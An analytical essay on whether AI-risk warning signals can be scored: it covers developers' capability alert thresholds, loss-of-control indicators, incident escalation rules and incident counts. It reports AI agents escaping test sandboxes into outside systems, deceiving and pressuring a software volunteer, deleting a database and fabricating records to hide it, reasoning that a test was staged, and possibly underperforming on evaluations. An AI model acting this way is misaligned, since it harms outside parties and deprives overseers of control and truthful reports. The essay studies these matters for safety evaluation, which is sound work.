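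The CBRN alert was on for at least 170 of the 473 days between the first and last model cards in the table, or 36 per cent. If Argon did reach the biological level, a randomly timed alert covering the same share of days would have had a 0.36 probability of being on just beforehand, so one such hit is very little evidence of skill.

If a continuous alert counts once, those seven alerts become three, one in cyber and two in CBRN. At most two events followed them, both in the same model.

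### When one company issues the alert and judges the event

Google DeepMind decides both whether a model has reached the alert threshold and whether it has reached the critical level, and it may use the same tests for both. By contrast, a seismologist who issues an earthquake alarm doesn't decide whether the earthquake happened.

The clearest example is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Experts tried to get the model to help with two threat scenarios, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both. These results set off the CBRN alert. But the average scores from the same exercise were modest, and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details, so the company judged the model to be below the critical level.

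This may be a sensible way to assess risk, but it makes scoring harder because errors in the tests affect both columns of the record. Suppose that ten of 20 models have a dangerous capability, but the tests miss it in four of them. The company then issues six correct alerts and records six models at the critical level. The four missed models appear as correct silences, so the recorded hit rate is 6/6, although the true rate is 6/10.

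An alert can also make the company more likely to notice the event. After the cyber alert came on, Google DeepMind began testing more often, and it ran extra cyber tests on 3.1 Pro because earlier models had passed the alert threshold. More testing is a reasonable response to an alert, but it creates the same bias that arises when tornado spotters look harder during a warning.

Outside testers provide a partial check. Independent groups tested Gemini 3 Pro using methods they chose themselves, and Google found their results consistent with its own, but Google still made the final judgement. To score the alerts properly, someone who didn't know which models had triggered them would have to use different tests to decide which models had reached a critical level.

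The phrase "cannot rule out" suits a safety decision, because the cost-loss rule can justify safeguards even at a low probability, but a two-by-two table has no cell for it. Counting such cases as events adds hits, counting them as non-events adds false alarms, and leaving them out removes the cases closest to the threshold.

Deep Think's first CBRN alert shows how much depends on that choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not set off the alert, and Deep Think, the next model in the table, may already have been at the critical level when it did. If further study had confirmed this, the alert would have given no advance warning, and the "safety buffer" would have failed. The company's later analysis concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, which made the alert a false alarm instead of a possible miss.

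### Definitions that changed during the record

The framework changed twice while these alerts were being counted. When Deep Think set off the CBRN alert, a model reached the critical level if it could significantly help an actor with few resources, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. From September 2025, a model reached that level if it could help actors with low to medium resources, leading to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

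Under the new definition, 3 Pro did not set off the alert, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Its score rose significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, and did not change significantly on a virology troubleshooting test. Google DeepMind says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, since knowing facts about a laboratory procedure is different from being able to carry it out. But the alert stopped between the two models while its definition was also changing, so the two results can't be treated as measurements against the same threshold.

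In April 2026, Google DeepMind revised its framework to add "tracked capability levels", meant to capture significant but not severe risks at a lower level of capability. One of them has almost the same definition as a critical level in the earlier framework. It covers a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model that reached this level would have counted as a critical event in March 2026 but not in May.

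The Argon summary that Mowshowitz quotes also lists this tracked level among those the model might be approaching. In February, the company had reported that 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for the old version. Since alert thresholds now apply only to critical levels, an analyst has to decide whether to include Argon's result in the record. If it counts as an event, it would be a miss, because the last published reading raised no alert.

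The levels don't form a single scale, so an analyst can't assume that a model will pass the tracked level first, the alert next and the critical level last. Gemini 3.7 Flash set off the alert for severe CBRN harm, yet the company ruled out the tracked level for significant harm "with reasonable confidence". These results may be consistent, because the two levels may involve different scenarios.

The company can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it. Under the framework, it may update the threshold to keep the buffer appropriate if the risk remains acceptable and the model's capabilities are far from the critical level. It may also make changes if progress is too fast for the existing buffer. Such changes may improve future alerts, but an analyst has to score the old alerts against the old threshold, because otherwise the company could remove its false alarms by moving the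 threshold.

### Why every rising indicator seems to work

AI capabilities have mostly risen from one generation of models to the next, so it is easy to find signals that come before a dangerous level. Gemini's version number passed 2.4 before anyone worried that Argon might be near the biological level, so an alert set at version 2.4 would have a perfect hit rate. The same is true of any other quantity that rises with time, if its threshold is set low enough.

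Suppose a test score rises steadily by *r* points a month, the alert threshold is *a* and the critical level corresponds to a score of *c*. If *a* is below *c*, the alert must come first, and the lead time is

$$\frac{c-a}{r}.$$

If the alert threshold is 10 points below the danger threshold and scores rise 2 points a month, the alert comes five months early. This placement guarantees a hit unless a model jumps past both thresholds between two assessments. The useful questions are how much warning the alert gave and whether it predicted the date of crossing the danger threshold better than a simple extrapolation.

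An alert should at least beat a rule that requires no dangerous-capability tests, such as issuing an alert with every new flagship model. This section counts 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as flagship models. The next table uses the generous reading, in which Argon reached both levels.

| Alert | Number issued | Hits, 6-month window | Hits, 12-month window | Hits, 18-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
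| Cyber tests | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CBRN tests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Every new flagship, in either domain | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The cyber alert adds no detectable information in this record, because issuing an alert for every model in the table would have given the same results. The alert was on for all four flagships, and its only additional hit came from 3.7 Flash, which also triggered it.

The CBRN tests look slightly better, because they gave no alert for three of the five models and still gave one at two months before Argon. However, two alerts assigned at random to those five models would include the last model 40% of the time. On the strict reading of Argon, there is no event for either rule to predict.

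Comparing domains at the same date reduces the effect of a shared trend. The framework has covered cyber, CBRN, manipulation, automated AI research, and stealth with situational awareness. In the models listed, alerts came on only in cyber and CBRN. Argon might be approaching levels in those two domains and in stealth. There were therefore alerts in two of the three domains where it might be approaching a level, and none in manipulation or automated AI research.

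Two alerts placed at random among the five domains would both fall among the three in 3 of 10 cases. The result is therefore weak evidence, and it depends on the generous reading. But general progress in AI can't explain the result as easily, because every domain had the same amount of time to advance. The same comparison could become a real test with more domains and several developers.

### OpenAI from High to Critical

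OpenAI uses its own scale, which ranks Critical above High. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it launched on 5 February 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

An analyst could try using High as an alert for Critical, although OpenAI did not present it as one. The lead time was 208 days, or just under seven months. High would count as a hit with a seven-month window but as a false alarm with a six-month window, which would have closed on 5 August, two days before OpenAI's first statement about Astra.

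The case has a clearer outcome than Argon because OpenAI eventually said the model had reached the level. But the order of the two levels isn't evidence of skill, since a steadily improving model has to pass the lower one first. The lead time might be informative if several developers' models took about as long to get from High to Critical. A single interval can't show whether seven months is typical, and this one starts from a precautionary judgement. OpenAI also assigned both levels, so the outcome isn't independent of the developer.

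The interval also cannot simply be added to Google DeepMind's record. The two companies define their levels differently, and Google DeepMind's cyber alert had been on for more than 15 months by the time of the Argon report.

### Checking alerts against outcomes outside the tests

One of Google DeepMind's critical levels describes something people could observe outside a test. A model reaches the first level for accelerating AI research if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind treats RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, as a "suitable leading indicator" of this ability.

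Scores are relative to a human-written solution, which counts as 1. Deep Think averaged 0.96, 3 Pro 1.04 and 3.1 Pro 1.27. All were below the alert threshold, and the Argon report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The alert was therefore correct to stay off each time, but an alert that never went off would have the same record. The company would also need to define "substantially" before the outcome is known, because AI progress can be measured in many ways.

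A randomised laboratory trial is the closest thing biology has to an outside outcome against which alert thresholds could be scored. Google DeepMind acknowledges that test scores are uncertain proxies for harm, especially where people need practical skills that are hard to learn from text. It describes preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Some could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the others had only the internet.

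This appears to be the trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, with 153 participants. Among those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

The trial found no evidence that the models helped novices finish, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.2 to 2.8. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. That is more than four times as many participants in total as this trial had.

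The trial also provides little evidence about whether the CBRN alert works. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not set off the alert, so a finding of no large effect would be consistent with the alert correctly staying off. Deep Think, which did set it off, is not among the models Google DeepMind names. To test the alert, researchers would have to compare models on both sides of the threshold and see whether novices did better with those above it. A trial of mid-2025 models can't test the alert for 3.7 Flash or Argon.

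A trial with novices also measures only part of the critical level. The current definition includes actors with medium resources, and outside testers of 3 Pro found that it might save time for technically trained users while giving less trained users little or no help. A model could therefore be dangerous when more skilled people use it, even if it doesn't help novices.

### How detection rates affect the warning

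Even a well-placed threshold gives no warning if the tests fail to detect the capability. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova and colleagues model both the danger from AI systems over time and testers' estimates of it. Testing can fail by giving a biased estimate of the danger or by detecting late that systems have crossed a threshold. They identify uncertainty about how capabilities develop and competition between developers as causes of both failures.

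A much simpler calculation shows how late a detection might be. Suppose a developer tests every *T* months, and each test has a probability *d* of detecting a capability that has passed the alert threshold. On average, the first test comes half an interval after the crossing, and failed tests add further intervals. The average delay is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

| Months between tests | Detection rate per test | Average delay |
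|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 80% | 2.25 months |
| 6 | 50% | 9 months |
| 6 | 80% | 4.5 months |

Tests every three months with a detection rate of 50 per cent detect that a model has crossed the alert threshold as soon, on average, as tests every six months with a rate of 80 per cent. If models take six months to get from the alert threshold to the critical level, quarterly tests have two chances to give a warning. Both tests miss 25 per cent of the time if the detection rate is 50 per cent, and 4 per cent of the time if it is 80 per cent.

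These figures assume that one test missing a capability doesn't make the next test more likely to miss it. But a test that gives a model too few attempts or the wrong tools may miss the same capability in the next model too. If every test had the same weakness, testing more often would hardly help.

A model might also perform worse on purpose when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and finds mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. The Argon report examines deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment. If it occurred, the alert and the judgement of the critical level could both be wrong in the same direction.

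The detection rate is also difficult to measure, because testers rarely know which models have a dangerous capability. Researchers can estimate it in a related case by training some models to have a harmless skill, hiding from the testers which models have it, and counting how often the tests find it. That would measure how well the tests detect the skill, but not how close the skill is to causing severe harm.

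## Can warning signs of AI incidents be scored?

Alert thresholds warn about what a model can do in tests. Other warning signs are things an AI system has already done, such as lying to its operator or getting round a restriction. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, organise such signs into a warning system. They adapted a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They define loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

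### Seven indicators and six levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define an indicator as a type of behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred, so it turns the alarm on.

They name seven indicators and present their evidence under eleven headings, each labelled with the indicators it illustrates. The table counts those labels and gives the date of the oldest source on AI behaviour cited under each.

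| Indicator | Meaning | Headings with this label | Oldest source on AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to comply | 4 | March 2023 |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | 4 | March 2023 |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | 3 | March 2023 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a goal that fitted training but is wrong in a new setting | 2 | November 2022 |
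| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings | 1 | February 2025 |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour | 1 | July 2023 |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or other resources beyond what is allowed | 0 | None |

According to the report's summary, all seven had already appeared, including in live use outside tests. None of the eleven headings is labeled as unauthorized resource acquisition, although one describes models that copied themselves to an outside server.

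The indications then feed into a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system or context |
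| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale and no effective correction |

### Scoring the summer of 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) assigned three groups of incidents from that summer to Level 2.

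| Developer or tester | What happened | Indicators assigned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke out of an isolated test and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization |
| Anthropic | Models in six test runs, told that they had no internet access, did have it and got into the systems of three organisations | Unauthorized resource acquisition |
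| UK AI Security Institute | Agents with permission to go online took 17 unsanctioned actions, and one used fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code | Unauthorized resource acquisition, deception, manipulation |

The title implies foresight, which an analyst can try to score. The events would be the three groups of incidents, and the alarm would be on whenever at least one indicator has an indication. That alarm was on by November 2022, when researchers described an agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin there. Six of the seven indicators were on by February 2025, 14 months before the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April 2026.

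The framework has no rule for turning an indicator off once it is on. The alarm fraction since November 2022 is therefore one, and the chance baseline is 3 × 1 = 3 hits. The framework scored three hits out of three, the same as a permanent alarm would, so the hits are no evidence that it can predict when incidents will happen.

Scoring the indicators separately doesn't strengthen the claim. Unauthorized resource acquisition appears in all three groups of incidents, but it is the only indicator that had no labelled case in February. Scheming and self-preservation, which had the most labelled cases, appear in none of the groups. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues never said that the indicators with the most evidence would come up first, so this doesn't refute them, but their list gave readers no reason to expect unauthorized resource acquisition more than the other six indicators.

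A leading indicator must also come before the event it is meant to predict. "Unauthorized resource acquisition" describes what the agents did at Hugging Face, so a signal of it at that moment would only detect the incident. A leading indicator would have to pick up something earlier and milder. The Institute for Security and Technology mentions two candidates. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same weakness in the test environment and given up. Another OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post its results on a public site, against an explicit instruction. Either could count as an alarm if it came before the breach, but scoring the indicator would also require counting similar episodes that no breach followed.

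Those episodes would be the false alarms, but the framework provides no way to identify them because it sets no period within which something worse should follow an indication. With a 12-month window, the video game result of November 2022 would count as a false alarm unless a production incident had followed by November 2023. Without a window, an incident at any later date could still make it a hit.

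An analyst could instead treat the summer's incidents as alarms and a full loss of control, Level 5, as the event. The analyst then couldn't score any alarm as a hit or a false alarm until the event occurs or a deadline passes.

### If the levels only grade severity

The institute would probably answer that the levels grade how serious the situation has become and were never meant as forecasts, so they should not be faulted for failing to predict incidents. Much in the February report supports this. The levels appear in a column headed "Severity Level" and are modeled partly on a US government scale for cyber incidents, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world had reached.

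However, accepting this answer means abandoning the claim in the August title. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the report's argument for the indicators, that early detection would let people intervene before they lose control.

A severity scale needs a different test, which is whether people who apply it separately to the same incident choose the same level. The wording here allows almost any level.

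- The agents were all running in tests when they went astray, so a strict reader could choose Level 1.
- The institute chose Level 2, because the agents reached live systems and the incidents pointed to the same indicator.
- The Hugging Face breach has two indicators in one system, which is enough for Level 3.
- The UK case has three indicators in a single incident, which is one of the conditions for Level 4.

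Level 4 is the hardest to apply because its conditions are separated only by semicolons, and a reader can't tell whether one is enough or all must hold. Any one of Level 3's conditions is enough, so the institute's choice of Level 2 needs more explanation than it gives.

Level 2 was also not new in August. The February report describes a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing, and then made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues label the heading that covers this incident with three indicators. One such incident is enough for Level 2 and arguably meets three of the four conditions for Level 4. If the scale had been at 2 or above since 2025, the August assessment shows no deterioration, even though the institute presents the incidents as grounds for new concern.

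### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Governments need a rule for deciding which incidents to escalate to a higher authority, and such a rule is easier to test than a list of worrying behaviours. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a rule from eight criteria and tested it on ten incidents, judging it in light of the laws in force in April 2026.

The criteria work as a series of gates, roughly as follows.

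1. Discard the incident if AI did not help cause it, or if the law excludes its field, such as military use.
2. Escalate at once if a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, somebody stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or its developer lost control of it.
3. Group the incident with earlier ones that share a root cause, and assess them together.
4. Rate the harm, and escalate if it is severe and crosses borders.
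5. Ask whether the damage is irreversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share.

An incident can end in escalation, which calls for international coordination, in an alert, which calls for sharing information, or in a discard.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes made by thousands of users | Escalate |
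| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Propaganda planted in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Military targeting systems | Discard |
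| Violent chats that OpenAI allegedly did not report before a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage. Because one step groups related incidents, the criteria also caught harm that builds up from many small cases. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak. A single image might rate two or three on the five-point severity scale, below the four needed to escalate, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole series at four or five.

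That success depends on judgement more than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level four in any category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. Both scored three in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding those scores up. Another assessor could have applied the same criteria and escalated neither.

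The study was designed to find missed incidents, and it is informative about those. It can't measure false alarms, because it includes no routine AI faults that reach the later gates and should be rejected there. The three discards only test whether the first gates remove incidents in which AI's role is missing or unconfirmed, or which fall outside the law. The researchers picked all ten incidents to cover serious risks, and no independent panel had decided beforehand which ones deserved escalation.

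Even if all three discards count as correct silences, they are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. A rule with a false alarm rate of 63 per cent would still get all three right one time in 20. An office that received 1,000 reports a year, five of which needed escalating, would send up about 50 unnecessary cases at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and more than 600 at 63 per cent, alongside at most five real ones.

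Gomez and colleagues also faced the problem of an alarm that is always on. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind has no start or end and occurs worldwide, so it always meets the cross-border criteria. Counting it as a trigger would keep the alarm on permanently, but ignoring it would mean missing a serious risk.

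Their remedy comes from banking, where firms expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set limit. An office monitoring chatbots would likewise respond to an unusual change in the rate of harm. The loss-of-control indicators could work the same way. An alarm that sounds when deception becomes twice as common as in the previous six months isn't bound to be on all the time, so somebody could count its false alarms. But this approach requires a baseline rate, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that recorded AI incidents are still too few to provide one.

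### Six runs in 141,006

One of the summer's disclosures does include the total number of runs reviewed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six that had reached outside systems, about one in 23,500. Those six runs came from three incidents. If the incidents were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the incident rate is about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs.

The rate depends on which runs could have gone wrong. Only runs with a live internet connection, which somebody had left in place by mistake, could have broken into anything. The Institute for Security and Technology doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had one. If 600 did, the rate among them was 1 per cent, and if 60 did, it was 10 per cent. The remaining runs are easy cases for giving no warning, like days on which nobody expected a tornado.

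For the UK tests, the institute reports the number of unsanctioned actions but not the number of runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of the 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If both models had equal opportunity and each action were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in 1,000 tries. But a single agent pursuing one plan can take many unsanctioned actions, so the 15 may amount to only a few independent events.

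The two sets of tests can't be compared either. The UK testers allowed internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, while Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was no internet access. A higher rate in the UK tests could come from those conditions or from a different definition of "unsanctioned".

The institute also finds three conditions that the incidents had in common: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. These may be useful warning signs, or they may just be common in hacking tests. If nine out of ten hacking tests met all three conditions, three randomly chosen tests would all meet them 73 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart requires comparing the incidents with tests that met the same conditions and ended without incident.

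Anthropic's logs could support a proper score because they include runs in which no incident occurred. In one incident, the model's reasoning included the thought that its next step would be a real attack if it took place on the real internet. The model then decided that the setting was staged and went ahead. Suppose a search of all 141,006 runs found a similar thought in 1 per cent of them, including all six affected runs. If the thought were unrelated to incidents, the chance of it appearing in all three independent incidents would be one in a million, so it would be a real warning sign. But about 1,400 runs would contain it, and 99.6 per cent of those alarms would be false. If half of all runs contained such a thought, it would appear in all three incidents by chance one time in eight.

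Incidents spread over several months can look like a sudden cluster if one discovery prompts others to search. All three disclosures came within about three weeks, and the institute asks whether models from the two developers had crossed a shared capability threshold. But Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, and OpenAI's agents began planning their attack together in early May. Anthropic's review came nine days after the Hugging Face disclosure and may have been a response to it.

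### What counts as one incident

An analyst who wants more than three events has to use the public databases, and the count depends on how each defines an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main databases. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only actual harm. The UK institute found no evidence that its agents' actions had caused harm, so that case is an event under the first definition and probably not under the second.

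Analysts have no rule for counting repeated failures. Anthropic's case could count as one incident because it had a single cause, three because it affected three organisations, or six because it took place in six runs. If an indicator had warned of the OpenAI and UK cases but missed Anthropic's, its hit rate would be 0.67, 0.40 or 0.25, depending on the count.

The number of incidents in the databases also depends on who notices and reports them. The databases draw heavily on news stories, and the AI Incident Database encourages volunteers with a leaderboard of who has submitted the most reports. Even inside companies, many incidents come to light only because a person reports them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Publicity about a warning sign can therefore raise the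 count even if no more incidents occur, just as tornado spotters may report more tornadoes during a warning.

New laws will change the counts again. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. California's law, SB 53, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition.

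A law that requires reporting raises the share of incidents that get recorded. If 40 qualifying incidents occur every month and the share reported rises from a quarter to three quarters, the recorded monthly count rises from 10 to 30. Any alarm that came on by chance shortly before the law took effect would appear to have predicted a tripling of incidents.

The duties also leave out much of what the loss-of-control indicators describe. The EU's definition requires actual harm. California's covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agent in the UK case deceived a volunteer on a software project, not its developer. Going by the wording Sidhu and colleagues give, none of the three groups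 of incidents clearly qualifies under California's law, so an official record there might show no events for the summer of 2026.

### Dividing incidents by use

AI systems do far more work each year, so incidents could multiply even while each use becomes safer. Road safety researchers account for this kind of growth by dividing deaths by distance driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) try to do the same for AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

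The incident index combines four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The usage index combines the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending, which counts double. Each series starts at one in 2023 where data exist. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent.

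Someone who warned in 2023 that AI incidents would become more common was right if they meant the number of incidents, but wrong if they meant the rate. No one can score a claim about incidents unless the person making it specifies which of the two they are predicting.

The direction of the result is fairly robust. Trout and colleagues recalculated it 45 times, leaving out one or two of the series each time, and the ratio fell in 44. In the exception, they kept only the company disclosures, which are missing much of their 2023 data.

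The size of the fall is much less certain. The company disclosures include accounts that Anthropic banned and content that OpenAI removed, which may be cases where the safeguards worked rather than failures of the AI. The usage index rises when models process more text to answer the same question. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1 times from 2024 to 2025 while messages grew 5.8 times, so the ratio of actions to messages fell by only about 12 per cent.

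Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including that three yearly figures can't establish a trend. Their lead author works at a company that underwrites AI risks, which has an interest in showing that such risks are insurable. The usage index is also the wrong denominator for loss of control. It mostly measures people chatting with an AI, but how often agents break out of test environments depends more on how many are running, for how long and with what access.

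### Counting scheming reports on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) avoid some of the bias towards newsworthy events by using posts from users themselves. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each mentioned AI and either included an image or linked to a shared chat. One language model removed the obviously irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Another scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 on how convincingly they showed an AI system acting covertly or against its user's wishes. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

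The monthly number rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many. To check whether people were just posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the number of all posts that passed the first filter, which rose to 1.7 times as many.

| Source | Growth in incidents | Growth in the comparison | Incidents relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues, 2023 to 2025 | 3.8 times | AI use, 19 times | Down 80% |
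| Trout and colleagues, OpenAI only, 2024 to 2025 | 5.1 times | Messages, 5.8 times | Down 12% |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues, October 2025 to March 2026 | 4.9 times | Flagged posts, 1.7 times | Up 2.9 times |

The rows are consistent because they cover different periods and different kinds of event. The comparison with posts corrects for how much people talk about scheming, but not for how much they use AI. If use kept growing at the average pace of the usage index, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in the four months between the first and last months of the study, and incidents would still have tripled relative to use. Growth in use could explain the whole increase only if the use of agents had grown almost fivefold in those four months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use of agents may have contributed to the increase, along with changes in the models' behaviour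 and more posts with good evidence.

The incident count could rise without any change in how AI systems behave, because the score depends partly on the quality of the evidence. This is a serious possibility, since 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly five, the minimum for inclusion. If users learned to post clearer screenshots, many borderline reports would reach that minimum. Raising the threshold to six would leave 182 incidents.

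The scoring passed the kind of check that the loss-of-control levels need. Two people scored 52 posts separately and agreed well, at 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. These results show that the scores are fairly consistent, but not that the posts are genuine.

Two schemes can each be consistent and still give different results for the same incident. The highest score in the collection, an eight, went to an agent that published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a popular software library after he rejected its code. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to what appears to be the same incident and got only an alert.

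This incident resembles the UK case a few months later, in which an agent also put pressure on the maintainer of a software project, but the resemblance was found by searching backwards through 698 reports. If each report had a one in 200 chance of resembling some later, more serious incident by luck, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one match. To judge whether the blog post was a warning, an analyst would have to know how many of the other 697 reports were also followed by a more serious incident that resembled them.

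## How can an indicator be judged before its event has occurred?

If an event has never happened, an indicator's hit rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. No AI system has yet caused the loss of control that the Institute for Security and Technology places at Level 5, so nobody can count hits or misses for an indicator of it. But an analyst can already fill in the other half of the two-by-two table by counting how often the alarm has been on and how often it has been off while nothing happened.

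The share of quiet months in which an alarm has been on limits how informative it can be. An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by H/F, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. Since H can't exceed one, the multiplier can't exceed 1/F. If the alarm has been on in 20 per cent of quiet months, it can raise the odds at most fivefold. An event with odds of 1 to 999 would then have a probability of at most 0.5 per cent after an alarm.

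Analysts need a substitute for events that have not yet occurred to estimate how close an indicator comes to its limit. They can ask forecasters what they would conclude from a signal, study milder events, or set up a test now and wait.

### What forecasters expect to learn

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute ask how much the answer to a nearer question would change a forecaster's mind about a distant one. They call this the nearer question's value of information.

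Write *U* for the distant event, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and *c* for the nearer one. The forecaster estimates the probability of each, and the probability of *U* if *c* happens. The probability of *U* if *c* doesn't happen follows from those three numbers. The measure then needs a distance between an old probability *q* and a new one *p*, for which the institute uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

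$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The value of information is the average distance the forecaster expects to move:

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } c)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

Someone who thinks *U* very unlikely can't expect to move far, whatever the question. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide by the value of learning for certain whether *U* will happen, which is

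$$-P(U)\ln P(U) - (1-P(U))\ln(1-P(U)).$$

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a sceptic who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent. The sceptic thinks a nearer event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41 per cent. The two distances are 0.0175 and 0.0023, so the value of information is

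$$0.2 \times 0.0175 + 0.8 \times 0.0023 = 0.0053.$$

Certainty about the catastrophe would be worth 0.0560, so the question provides about 9.5 per cent of the maximum.

The sceptic's numbers also imply a complete two-by-two table, which for 10,000 imagined futures looks like this.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer event happens | 67 | 1,933 | 2,000 |
| Nearer event doesn't happen | 33 | 7,967 | 8,000 |
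| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The implied hit rate is 0.67 and the implied false alarm rate is 0.20. The noise-to-signal ratio, 0.29, would have ranked this indicator second among the 15 for currency crises. But nobody has observed any of these futures, so the table shows only one person's beliefs. A forecaster convinced that comets foretell disasters would give a high value to a question about comets.

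### Are expert questions nine times as informative?

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews with experts produce better questions than the ones already popular on forecasting platforms. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting short-term events. Each named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of extinction risk. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

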